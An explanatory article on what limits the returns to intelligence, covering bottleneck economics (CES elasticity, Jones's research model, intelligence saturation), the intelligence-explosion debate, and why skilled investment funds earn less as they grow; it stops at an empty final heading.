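# Capacity limits on the returns to intelligence: trading, drug discovery, persuasion, hacking and research

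## Returns to intelligence and what can cap them

The return to intelligence is how much more of a given outcome an actor gets from more or better thinking when everything else stays the same. The actor might be a person, a company or an AI system, and the outcome might be dollars earned in a year, diseases cured in a decade or votes changed in an election. The idea comes from economics, where the return to labor on a farm is what one more worker adds to the harvest. Economists and AI researchers use it to argue about how much and how fast machines that think better than people could change the world.

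An outcome can be written as Y = F(T, X), where T is the quality or quantity of thinking and X is everything else, including laboratories, money, laws, rivals and the time available. The return to intelligence is the extra Y from a little more T while X stays fixed, which is the slope of the curve when Y is plotted against T. A capacity limit, or cap, is a bound set by something in X, beyond which better thinking adds little. The cap moves when X changes, so a claim that intelligence "runs out" in some field means little until its author names the outcome, the inputs that stay fixed and the deadline.

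The horizontal axis is a simplification because it treats intelligence as a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against a single linear scale, since AI systems combine superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within one field. Drawing a separate curve for each task avoids this objection, but there is no reason to expect the curve for chess to resemble the one for diplomacy.

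### Four kinds of limit

People who say that being smarter stops helping may mean any of four things. One is that performance has a hard ceiling. For example, a careful child can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and no machine can do better than draw against that child.

Diminishing returns differ from a hard limit because results keep improving, but each further gain takes more effort than the last. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Each halving of the starting error then adds one day of useful prediction, so cutting the error a thousandfold adds only about ten days.

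A delay determines when a result arrives without changing the result itself. If a wine needs ten years in the cellar, a smarter winemaker still has to wait ten years. Delays are easy to mistake for ceilings because the winemaker's skill appears to earn nothing over five years, even though it earns a good deal over twenty.

Finally, rivals can erase a gain by making the same improvement. One job applicant who writes a better letter gets more interviews. If every applicant's letter improves equally, nobody gets ahead, because the number of jobs stays the same. The curve for a single applicant slopes upward only because X includes the other applicants and holds their skill constant. For an AI developer with a temporary lead, this limit is the least restrictive of the four at first, but it can become the most restrictive once others catch up.

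### Private gain, social gain and extra copies

A trader who learns a day before anyone else that frost has killed half the coffee crop can buy coffee cheaply on Monday and sell it at a profit on Tuesday. The profit comes from the people who sold on Monday, and the trade produces no extra coffee. In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished foreknowledge, which is early news of what everyone will learn anyway, from discovery, which reveals something that would otherwise stay hidden. He concluded that, in a simple model where people can only trade what they already own, a community should pay an outsider nothing to tell all its members at once which future is coming. Outside that model, early news of a frost has some social use because roasters can ration their stocks, but the trader's profit doesn't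 measure that use.

With inventions, by contrast, society usually gains more than the inventor does. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming captured about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from their innovations over the postwar period, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*. The rest went mostly to customers. Better thinking about drugs could therefore help patients enormously while hardly raising a company's profits, so a cap on what an actor can earn is weak evidence of a cap on what it can achieve.

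"Better or more plentiful thinking" also covers both smarter thinking and more copies of the same thinker, which can have quite different returns. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates the difference with a 1999 chess game. Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" that chose its moves by majority vote, with help from young chess stars. More than fifty thousand people took part at least once. The team played far above the level of its best individual members, so numbers helped, but Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's public forum, which weakens the example considerably. The game is also a poor guide to AI because copies of a program, unlike human voters, can share a skill completely.

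Copies help least when the work has to be done in sequence. Yudkowsky points out that Intel did not double its research staff to bring out new chips twice as fast, presumably because each generation of discoveries builds on the last. Faster thinking does help with a long sequence, until the remaining steps are ones the thinker has to wait for.

### Market depth, feedback and counterparties

Three caps recur across trading, science, persuasion and crime. One is market depth, which is how much an actor can trade for a given price impact, meaning how far their own buying or selling moves the price against them. For example, someone who knows old cameras notices a flea-market stall selling $60 models for $20. They make $120 on the first three, but then the stallholder raises the price, and the local collectors, who now have cameras, offer less. Being better at spotting underpriced cameras would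 not increase the number for sale.

Feedback is the result of a trial, and it varies in speed, cost and reliability. A baker who changes a recipe in the morning can taste the difference by lunchtime. An apple breeder plants a seed and waits years for the first fruit, and even then may not know whether the flavor came from the parent trees or from a wet summer. If both became twice as intelligent, the baker would probably pull further ahead.

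A gain that depends on a counterparty, the person or institution on the other side of a trade, message or payment, can be limited by that party's money, attention or willingness. A lawyer who wins a flawless judgment against a debtor with $500 in the bank collects $500. The most persuasive letter has no effect on someone who never opens it. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, recalls another example from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski. In the mid-1960s, after years of faster and bigger airplanes, many people expected the trend to continue, and Boeing gave its planned supersonic airliner priority over the 747. Airliners now fly no faster than the 747 did. Engineers could build a faster one, and Concorde carried passengers until 2003, but too few people would pay for the speed and too few countries would accept the noise.

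All three cases lack a complement, an input without which thinking produces nothing. Amodei compares this to an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little from hiring more pilots. Yudkowsky gives a numerical example in which every meal needs one hot dog and one bun. Each bun takes one unit of work, while the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, the third three, and so on. Nine meals take 45 units for the hot dogs and nine for the buns, or 54 in all. If buns took no work, the same 54 units would still produce only nine meals, because ten hot dogs take 55. How much a scarce input limits the returns to other inputs depends on how easily they can replace it, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

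It is not always obvious which input is scarce. Yudkowsky's test is whether a facility runs at night. Most laboratories close so that their researchers can sleep, which implies that the researchers' thinking limits the work. Observatories and particle accelerators schedule every minute, so astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. Amodei looks for discoveries that somebody could have made much earlier, since a long delay suggests that insight was scarce. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune component behind CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes in general. Both tests are rough (a laboratory may close at night because night staff are expensive), but they provide some evidence about which input is scarce.

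### From "thinkism" to marginal returns

The modern argument began as an attack on a story in which a smarter-than-human AI works out how proteins fold in a few hours, orders custom proteins by email and has molecular machinery within days. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, replied in September 2008 with *Thinkism*, an essay on the blog The Technium. Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that nobody will learn how cells age by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the necessary data do not exist yet, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would discover nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

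Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science, so most of the essay describes delays, and its argument is much stronger against a forecast of days than against one of decades. The need for a collider, however, is a limit that holds until somebody builds one. A later restatement, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, makes the more modest claim that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient, which hardly anyone disputes.

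In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky wrote that whether this happens depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking power an AI gets by using its thinking to improve itself. He compared the process to a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to. Below one the reaction dies out, slightly above one it grows steadily, and well above one it explodes. If the AI improves only in proportion to the logarithm of the work put into improving it, the process soon stalls.

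Yudkowsky took Kelly's kind of objection seriously and expected an AI to spend some time waiting on slow instruments. He thought the wait might not look long from outside, though, because the AI would work on getting faster instruments and would extract far more from existing data. He also argued in the paper that if thinking alone could predict protein structures, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. That argument has held up badly so far. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure-prediction system, won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but no such nanotechnology has followed. AlphaFold also didn't work by thought alone, because it learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring.

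Amodei gave the question its current name, the "marginal returns to intelligence". He rejected both the view that superintelligence would transform the world in days and the view that it would add very little. His essay lists five factors that limit intelligence or complement it. The last column sorts them by the kinds of limit described above.

| Factor | Amodei's example | Usual form |
|---|---|---|
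| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and experiments often have to follow one another | Delay |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little data to choose between them | Ceiling until new data arrive |
| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies under gravity | Steeply diminishing returns |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements on clinical trials, habits, governments | Delay, sometimes a ceiling |
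| Physical laws | The speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit | Hard ceiling |

The list leaves out competition, the depth of a market and how much money a buyer has. That makes sense for an essay about what humanity could gain from cures and growth, but anyone asking what a single actor could earn or seize has to add them.

Amodei also expects many of the limits to weaken over time. An AI might find a way to learn in a dish what now takes a live animal, or help to build a bigger particle accelerator, so that intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors". One participant in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks even this concedes too much to the limits, and doubts that anyone could be confident a bottleneck has no workaround when AI may put more intellectual labor into it than civilization has ever spent on any topic. That is a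 fair objection to such confidence, but it does not show that workarounds would come quickly, and speed is most of what matters in a five-year or ten-year forecast.

### Does intelligence itself level off?

In 2026 this claim became mixed up with a separate one, that intelligence itself has an upper bound. AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, yet employment and productivity looked fairly ordinary. The economics writer Noah Smith set out two explanations in his newsletter, Noahpinion. One was Ruxandra Teslo's, which blamed bottlenecks such as governance. The other was the upper bound, which François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, had conjectured in March. Chollet sees intelligence as a conversion ratio, and compares raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a tower higher. Once the ball is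 nearly a sphere, any improvement is marginal. He thinks the smartest people are not quite at that point, but that tools already give them much of what machines would have over them, such as speed and perfect memory.

Chollet's conjecture concerns how good thinking can get, while an external cap limits what good thinking can achieve. Yudkowsky had made the same distinction for evolution, separating the cognitive return on a bigger brain from the fitness return on better cognition. John von Neumann, for example, was reputedly the cleverest person of the twentieth century but had only one child. Either return can level off without the other doing so. Even if Chollet is wrong and minds can improve indefinitely, an apple breeder still has to wait for the tree to grow.

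Smith groups some arguments with Chollet's that belong on the other side of that line. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, because the events are partly random and good forecasters are already close to the limit. That is a hard limit set by elections themselves. The investor Clifford Sosin makes the same point as Kelly when he says that a smarter reasoner does not produce new facts.

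The evolutionary record offers a little evidence against Chollet's claim of an early plateau. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Yudkowsky argues that if extra thinking had stopped helping, each improvement in the brain's efficiency should have produced a smaller brain, which could do the same thinking with less energy. Instead the brain grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concedes that this growth seems to have stopped recently, so the record cannot show what the returns are now.

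The programmer Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, objects that human intelligence is near-optimal only on the kinds of task evolution tested. People can hold about seven items in mind at once. They can store 500 variables in a notebook, but they still have to relate them a few at a time, so they miss patterns that involve hundreds. Towell's example is protein folding, which people with supercomputers failed to solve for decades before AlphaFold. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold succeeded through memory and speed, which his conjecture doesn't count as intelligence. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the word "intelligence" means. It is also an old one. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answered an earlier Chollet essay on whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

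How we define intelligence matters less for its returns, because more thinking counts as well as better thinking. Smith gives three reasons why AI could be enormously valuable even if Chollet is right. Firms can build more of it whenever they like, which they can't do with people. It could record and improve the countless small tricks that make a factory good, such as those Zeiss uses to make mirrors for chipmaking machines, which no employee could write down in full. And it might exploit regularities too diffuse for any person to grasp, which Smith calls "cloud laws". The third reason is a guess, but the first is nearly certain. Outside caps also matter most for the first, because a million extra copies of a good AI biologist would all need somewhere to run their experiments.

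## Weak links: how one slow input limits the gain from smarter ones

Imagine a research group of two people. One takes a day to design each experiment, and the other takes a day to run it. Each design depends on the last result, so they take turns and get one result every two days. If the designer becomes a hundred times faster, a result takes slightly more than one day. Even if design took no time at all, each experiment would still take a day to run, so faster design can at most double the group's output.

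Economists describe such cases with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, which is a kind of adjustable average. Let a and b be the speeds of the two tasks, both starting at 1. Output is then

Y = (½a^θ + ½b^θ)^(1/θ)

where θ determines how far plenty of one task makes up for too little of the other. At θ = 1 this is the ordinary average, so a fast designer can fully compensate for slow experiments. The two researchers are a case of θ = −1, the harmonic average. Computer engineers use the same average, under the name Amdahl's law, to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. As θ falls towards minus infinity, Y approaches the smaller of the two speeds, as with Yudkowsky's hot dogs and buns.

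The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − θ), measures how much producers change their mix of inputs when prices change. If σ is 0.5 and one input becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, producers use only about 5 percent more of it relative to the other. The table shows output when b stays at 1 and a grows.

| θ | Elasticity σ | Y when a = 100 | Y as a grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
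| 1 | Infinite | 50.5 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30.3 | Unlimited |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | Unlimited |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Minus infinity | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The dividing line is an elasticity of one. Below it, θ is negative, so a^θ shrinks towards zero as a grows, and Y ends up depending only on b. Task b is then a weak link, an essential task whose slow progress limits the overall result however good the other tasks become. The economist Benjamin Jones (2026) said that "bottlenecks kill infinities" in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

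The limit also depends on how the group can reassign its people. Once design takes no time, the designer can help with the experiments. If two people run them twice as fast as one, a result takes half a day, and output rises fourfold instead of twofold.

### Benjamin Jones's model of research

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies this function to research with many tasks. A laboratory's rate of progress on some outcome, such as survival from a particular cancer, is a CES average of how much it does of each task, with θ below zero. People can do every task, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some of them. The effect of better AI depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and θ, which measures the strength of the bottlenecks.

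The laboratory has a fixed budget and spends it where it buys the most progress. It gives a task to a machine only if the machine does more of it per dollar than a person. When machines improve, the laboratory can move money to the tasks that people still do, much as the idle designer went to help with the experiments.

Let s be the share of the budget that goes on machines, and let b now stand for θ/(θ − 1), which is the same as 1 − σ. If machines become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

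(1 − s + sλ^(−b))^(−1/b)

The term sλ^(−b) reflects the remaining cost of machine tasks. It vanishes as λ grows, which leaves a limit of (1 − s)^(−1/b). Here 1 − s is the share of the budget that went to people, whose work is the only remaining cost in the limit.

American and OECD statistics put labor at about two-thirds of research spending, so Jones sets s at 1/3. With θ = −1, b is ½ and the exponent is −2. If machines became infinitely intelligent but did only the tasks they do now, progress would speed up by a factor of (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. This overstates the gain from AI, because it also treats every microscope and particle accelerator as infinitely productive. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, the factor is (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44.

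AI can also take over tasks that people do now. If people keep a fraction h of their present tasks, the limit becomes (h(1 − s))^(−1/b). If AI takes over a quarter of human tasks and is infinitely good at everything machines do, progress is at most four times as fast. If it takes over 90 percent, progress is at most 225 times as fast.

All these limits have the form u^(−1/b), where u is the share of today's budget spent on tasks that AI neither improves nor takes over. The middle column of results below uses Jones's θ of −1, and the columns on either side apply his formula to stronger and weaker bottlenecks.

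| What infinitely good machines do | u | Limit if σ = 1/3 | Limit if σ = 1/2 | Limit if σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of present machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.3 | 1.44 | 1.7 |
| All present machine tasks | 2/3 | 1.8 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| Those and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
| Those and 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |
| Those and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 58 | 225 | 3,375 |

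The share of research tasks that AI can do matters at least as much as how well it does them, though neither helps much alone. Jones assumes that machines already do half of all research tasks. If they took over 90 percent of the rest and were only as productive as today's machines, progress would roughly double. If they were ten times as productive, progress would be 14 times as fast, and if they were a hundred times as productive, 59 times. Jones calculates that AI, however intelligent, must take over about half of human research tasks to speed up progress tenfold. Amodei has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI researchers working at many times human speed. In Jones's model, even they would not achieve a tenfold speedup if more than half of today's human tasks had to be done outside a computer.

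The multiples apply to the initial rate of progress per dollar of research. Later gains could be smaller, because discoveries in many fields get harder as the easy ones run out. Bottlenecks can also occur at more than one level. For example, living much longer requires progress against cancer, heart disease and dementia, so a breakthrough in one leaves the others as weak links.

Still, a small increase in growth can matter a great deal if it lasts. Productivity growth of 1.8 percent a year would make people about 15 times richer in 150 years. Growth 1.44 times as fast, or 2.6 percent a year, would make them about 50 times richer.

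### When the weak link is physical

Jones allows the tasks that stay slow to differ between fields, whereas Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the whole economy into the same two sectors. The intelligence sector covers work that people could do remotely, and the physical sector covers work that needs a person or machine on site. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take. AI might write far better teaching materials, but a teacher still has to explain them to a room full of children.

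In Kording and Marinescu's model, the outputs of the intelligence and physical sectors combine through a CES function with an elasticity of 0.6. If physical output stays fixed, total output levels off however much AI there is, which they call intelligence saturation. This limit is proportional to physical output, so it rises as people build more machines and buildings. America's capital input grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, while the price of having AI do a given task has recently halved about every six months.

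The model also shows what might happen to wages, because workers can move between the sectors. As AI takes over intelligence tasks, the greater supply of intelligence makes physical workers more productive, which raises wages. But people who lose their desk jobs move into physical work, which pushes wages down. In the baseline simulation, which holds the stock of AI and of physical capital fixed, wages rise at first and then fall.

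Kording and Marinescu chose two parameters to illustrate that rise and fall in wages, not to forecast it. The parameters are the weight of capital within the physical sector and the weight of that sector in the economy. When they raise the sector's weight in the economy from 0.20 to 0.35, wages rise all the way to full automation.

Kording and Marinescu get different results when the stock of AI grows. In these runs, AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years. If the stock doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. If it doubles every two years, wages rise more slowly but do not fall. In a third run, they keep the slower growth but raise the elasticity to 1.33, so that intelligence can replace physical work fairly easily. Wages then fall before automation is complete, but afterwards they can grow without limit. Easy substitution removes the cap on output,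 but until automation is complete, physical work protects wages less.

### How strong is the evidence for a low elasticity?

Most of the direct estimates concern capital and labor. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. For capital and labor, they cite an estimate of 0.3 from a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues, and newer estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval and 0.4 to 0.5 from Young. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them for the tasks machines already do and also use them for new tasks. The estimates include both responses, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks.

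Kording and Marinescu's figure of 0.6 also comes from Oberfield and Raval's work on American manufacturing. Nobody has directly measured the elasticity between physical and intelligence output, so Kording and Marinescu used the one between capital and labor, treating capital as a rough proxy for physical output and labor as one for intelligence output. These categories match only loosely, because much factory labor is physical and much modern capital is software.

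Spending patterns offer more evidence. If the elasticity is below one, an input that becomes much cheaper should take a smaller share of spending, because people don't buy enough extra to make up for the fall in price. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the dot-com years but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. Similarly, Benjamin Jones said in his talk that people spend far more on restaurants, which work much as they did fifty years ago, than on computers.

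He also pointed out that calculations per dollar have improved by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) has only about tripled. This is strong evidence against easy substitution but weaker evidence for an elasticity below one. At an elasticity of exactly one, where the gain has no cap, a 10^17-fold improvement in an input that receives 3 percent of income would multiply output by 10^(17 × 0.03), or about 3.2, which is close to the observed increase. The falling income share is better evidence because it distinguishes an elasticity below one from an elasticity of exactly one.

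For research, the value θ = −1 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. However, their estimates rely on differences between the people in research teams. Jones thinks the same principles apply to machines, and they may, but the harm a weak co-author does to a paper can tell us little about how much a slow laboratory limits a brilliant AI. For AI research, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated an elasticity of either 2.58 or −0.10, depending on the specification.

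Kording and Marinescu add some looser evidence that returns to intelligence diminish. They cite work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showing that research productivity has fallen steadily as the number of researchers has grown. It may have fallen simply because researchers found the easiest ideas first, which would happen even if every laboratory had all the equipment it needed. They also cite a survey from late 2024 in which generative AI saved American workers about 1.4 percent of their time on average. Those workers were using early chatbots, so the result is weak evidence about AI that can do most of a job.

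### Working around a weak link

All these estimates come from fairly small changes, while the argument about AI concerns enormous ones. The elasticity could be higher or lower for enormous changes than for small ones. With more time, firms can reorganize. A factory that cannot replace a worker on this year's assembly line may be able to build a different line that doesn't need that job.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had improved as fast as they did. The figure is rough, because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each year, and they call the measurement "heroic". But it is consistent with Benjamin Jones's result that better machines achieve little if they keep doing the same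 tasks.

Substitution can also get harder as one input grows. Suppose an economy produces software and houses. A little extra on-screen work goes mostly into software, where it is easy to use, so the measured elasticity of substitution is high. After a thousandfold increase in on-screen work, people have all the software they want but still need builders for houses. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the same possibility for AI research, where progress could come to depend on scarce labor, computing power or data.

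Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper on the grounds that a clever actor would direct its intelligence at the weak link. In the paper's model, a single stock of ideas raises productivity across all tasks, but real firms have strong incentives to improve whichever task is holding them back. Coey also doubts that parameters fitted to the past forty years will still hold with AI, which may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. Better machines might also make people more productive at the bottleneck tasks, which the model rules out by assuming that each task is done either by people or by machines.

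Jones and Tonetti's framework leaves some room for redesign, since it treats a new method as a better way of doing an old task. Tilling the soil, for example, remains one task whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox or with a GPS-guided tractor. Asked a similar question after his talk, Benjamin Jones agreed that AI could help to overcome bottlenecks, but expected that other tasks would then become the bottleneck. He thought AI would have its largest effects in fields such as coding, where the whole job already happens on a computer.

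In Jones's formula, getting around a weak link means reducing u, the share of the budget that AI does not touch. With θ = −1, every halving of u quadruples the limit. The formula gives the right limit for any fixed u, but it doesn't predict how quickly u will fall, because Jones takes the division of tasks between people and machines as given. Coey is right that much of the disagreement is about how quickly u will fall. Jones and Tonetti do let automation speed up further automation in their simulations of the whole economy, and growth still accelerates slowly in most of them. Coey offers no rival model, and concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

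The incentive to fix bottlenecks is also old. Anyone who could build houses or teach children at a tenth of the cost could have made a fortune at any time in the past fifty years, yet construction and education have changed far less than farming or computing. Perhaps they lacked cheap intelligence, and Jones himself thinks AI may suit services that earlier machines could not improve. But the record gives no reason to expect that the prospect of profit alone will remove weak links.

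Modelers choose how to divide work into tasks. One economist might count "run the trial" as one task, while another divides it into recruiting patients, giving doses, waiting and analyzing the data. If the first says that AI can do 90 percent of tasks and the second says 70 percent, the limits under Jones's other assumptions are 225 and 25. Measuring u in dollars rather than by counting tasks removes some of this arbitrariness, because splitting a task in two does not change what it costs. But it does not determine θ, since two steps within a trial may be much harder to substitute for each other than two whole projects.

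*Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, considers jobs in which doing one task keeps a worker good at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them for practice. Automating the rest adds more, because the firm can then hand the whole group over to machines. Early evidence of small gains from AI could therefore understate later gains, even if every individual task has been assessed correctly.

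Jones suggests measuring the strength of bottlenecks by experiment. PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, already divides the work into 8,316 parts that graders can score separately. Researchers could vary how well a system does some parts and measure how much worse the finished replication gets. Ordinary benchmarks do not show this, because they usually report the percentage of correct answers. That percentage is an arithmetic average, which can be high even when a few failures ruin the whole result, as when a rocket cannot launch because 2 percent of its parts do not work.

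## Why skilled investors earn less as they manage more

Investment funds are a good place to measure the return to skill, because many of them report both what they earn and how much money they manage. An active fund picks investments to try to beat a passive benchmark, such as an index fund that holds the whole market. Its alpha is its return minus that of a comparable benchmark. If the benchmark earns 7 percent in a year and an equally risky fund earns 9 percent, the fund's alpha is 2 percent.

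Alpha is a return per dollar, and skilled investors are usually limited by how many dollars they can invest at that return. Large orders move prices against the buyer, and a manager with more money than the best ideas can absorb has to put the rest into worse ones. A fund with a brilliant manager can therefore earn an ordinary return.

### Who keeps the reward for skill

Mutual funds pool the savings of the general public. On average, active funds did not beat passive benchmarks, and a fund's success in one year was a poor guide to the next. Investors still moved their money to recent winners, and managers earned a great deal. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) showed that skilled managers and rational investors could produce this pattern, which many researchers had taken as evidence that the winners were lucky and the investors irrational.

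Suppose a manager can beat the benchmark by 8 percent a year when she invests a small sum. At first nobody knows this, including her. After a few good years, investors raise their estimate of her skill and send her more money. Her alpha shrinks as her trades get larger, but investors keep adding money as long as they expect to beat the benchmark after paying her fee. If the fee is 2 percent, they stop when they expect an alpha of 2 percent before fees, because they would then do only as well as in an index fund. After a bad year, they lower their estimate and withdraw some of their money.

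Once a skilled manager's fund has grown, its returns after fees look like those of a manager with no skill. Her income is still higher because she collects 2 percent of a much larger fund. She keeps the whole gain because skill is scarce and investors' money is plentiful, so she could easily replace any investor who asked for a share. Economists call this kind of income a rent.

Berk and Green then estimated how much skill managers would need for the model to reproduce the survival rates of American mutual funds and the way money followed past returns. With a fee of 1.5 percent, the model fit best when new managers had an average first-dollar alpha (the alpha on a very small sum) of 6.5 percent a year. About 80 percent of managers could then cover their fees on the first dollar. These figures depend on the model being right, and they are rough because Berk and Green matched it to the data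 by eye.

Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model in Berk and Green (2004) mishandles what happens when investment gains and losses push a fund away from its best size. That objection concerns how funds change over time. A fund still has a best size as long as alpha keeps falling as the fund grows.

### The best size for a fund

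Ardia and Barras (2024), in *Value Creation in the Hedge Fund Industry*, use a simple version of the idea in which alpha falls along a straight line:

α = a − bw

Here w is the money that investors have put into the fund, a is the first-dollar alpha, and b is the fall in alpha for each extra dollar. The fund's value-added, in dollars a year, is its alpha before fees multiplied by w:

V = aw − bw²

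An extra dollar changes value-added, V, by a − 2bw. V is highest when this change is zero, at w = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). Alpha at that size is a/2, half of what the manager could earn on a very small sum.

In Berk and Green's model, a manager who cares only about her own income will choose this size. If she charges a fee of f, investors add money until a − bw = f. The fund's size is then (a − f)/b, and her income is f(a − f)/b. Her income is highest when f = a/2, which makes the fund's size a/(2b) and gives her a²/(4b), all of the value added.

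Suppose a is 12.5 percent and b is 1.5 percentage points for each $10 million.

| Money managed | Alpha before fees | Value-added per year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 11% | $1.1 million |
| $20 million | 9.5% | $1.9 million |
| $42 million | 6.25% | $2.6 million |
| $60 million | 3.5% | $2.1 million |
| $83 million | 0% | $0 |
| $100 million | −2.5% | −$2.5 million |

The fund makes the most money at about $42 million, although its percentage return is higher at every smaller size. At $60 million it still beats its benchmark, but each extra dollar reduces earnings on the rest of the money by more than it adds.

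These values of a and b are the averages that Ardia and Barras estimated for hedge funds, which serve institutions and wealthy investors and can borrow or bet on falling prices. But $42 million is not the average of the funds' best sizes, because b varies from fund to fund. Suppose two funds both have an a of 12.5 percent, but b is 0.5 points for one and 2.5 points for the other, which still averages 1.5. Their best sizes are $125 million and $25 million, and their best values are $7.8 million and $1.6 million. The average best size is then $75 million and the average best value is $4.7 million, both far higher than the figures calculated from the average a and b. Real funds vary more than these two. The median b in the data is only 0.4 points, because some funds with a very high b pull up the mean.

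### When better ideas are harder to scale

How much a manager gains from becoming more skilled depends on what happens to b.

| Change | Best size | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| a doubles, b stays the same | Doubles | Quadruples |
| a and b both double | Stays the same | Doubles |
| a doubles, b quadruples | Halves | Stays the same |

More generally, if b is proportional to a^k, the most money the fund can make is proportional to a^(2−k). When k is zero, a more skilled manager earns more on each dollar and can also invest more dollars. When k is 2, greater skill raises the fund's percentage return but not the amount of money it makes.

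Leverage, which means investing borrowed money, produces that last case. Suppose a fund borrows a dollar for every dollar its investors put in. While the fund is small, each investor's dollar earns twice the alpha, so a doubles. But the fund also trades two dollars for each dollar from investors. As it takes in more of their money, alpha per dollar traded therefore falls twice as fast, and each investor's dollar bears that fall on two traded dollars, so b quadruples. The fund reaches its most profitable total position with half as much of its investors' money and makes the same profit.

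Leverage explains much of why hedge funds look so skilled. Ardia and Barras put average hedge fund leverage at 3.3. They calculate that without it, the average first-dollar alpha would fall from 12.5 to 3.8 percent and the average b from 1.5 to 0.2 points. The averages for mutual funds are 2.6 percent and 0.2 points.

The data cover 2,517 hedge funds between 1994 and 2020. The average fund added $5.7 million a year, in year-2000 dollars. In the sample, equity funds pick stocks, macro funds bet on the direction of whole markets, and arbitrage funds mainly look for mispriced debt.

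| Type of fund | Average a | Average b, in points per $10 million | Average value-added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | 13.2% | 1.94 | $4.4 million |
| Macro | 11.5% | 1.45 | $1.8 million |
| Arbitrage | 12.5% | 0.99 | $9.8 million |

The three types had similar first-dollar alphas but very different results in dollars. Arbitrage funds did best, with the lowest b. Macro funds did worst, largely because investors gave them far too much money.

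The most valuable tenth of funds did not have the highest first-dollar alphas either. Their median a was 15 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for all funds, and their median b was 0.09 points, compared with 0.40. In the formula for the best value, the difference in a would double the result, and the difference in b would more than quadruple it. Ardia and Barras chose this group by its estimated value-added, so luck probably exaggerates both differences. Still, scalability seems to matter at least as much as the quality of the ideas.

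Ardia and Barras also find that a and b are strongly correlated across funds, and conclude that great ideas are inherently difficult to scale. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, though the conclusion may be true. Leverage raises both numbers even if every fund has the same ideas. Estimation error also links them, because a fitted line that is too steep will also start too high. Competition should also produce the correlation, since nobody would bother with a strategy that is expensive to trade unless it paid well on a small scale. The value of k for skill alone, which determines how much a better forecaster can earn, remains unknown.

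### Funds that grow too large

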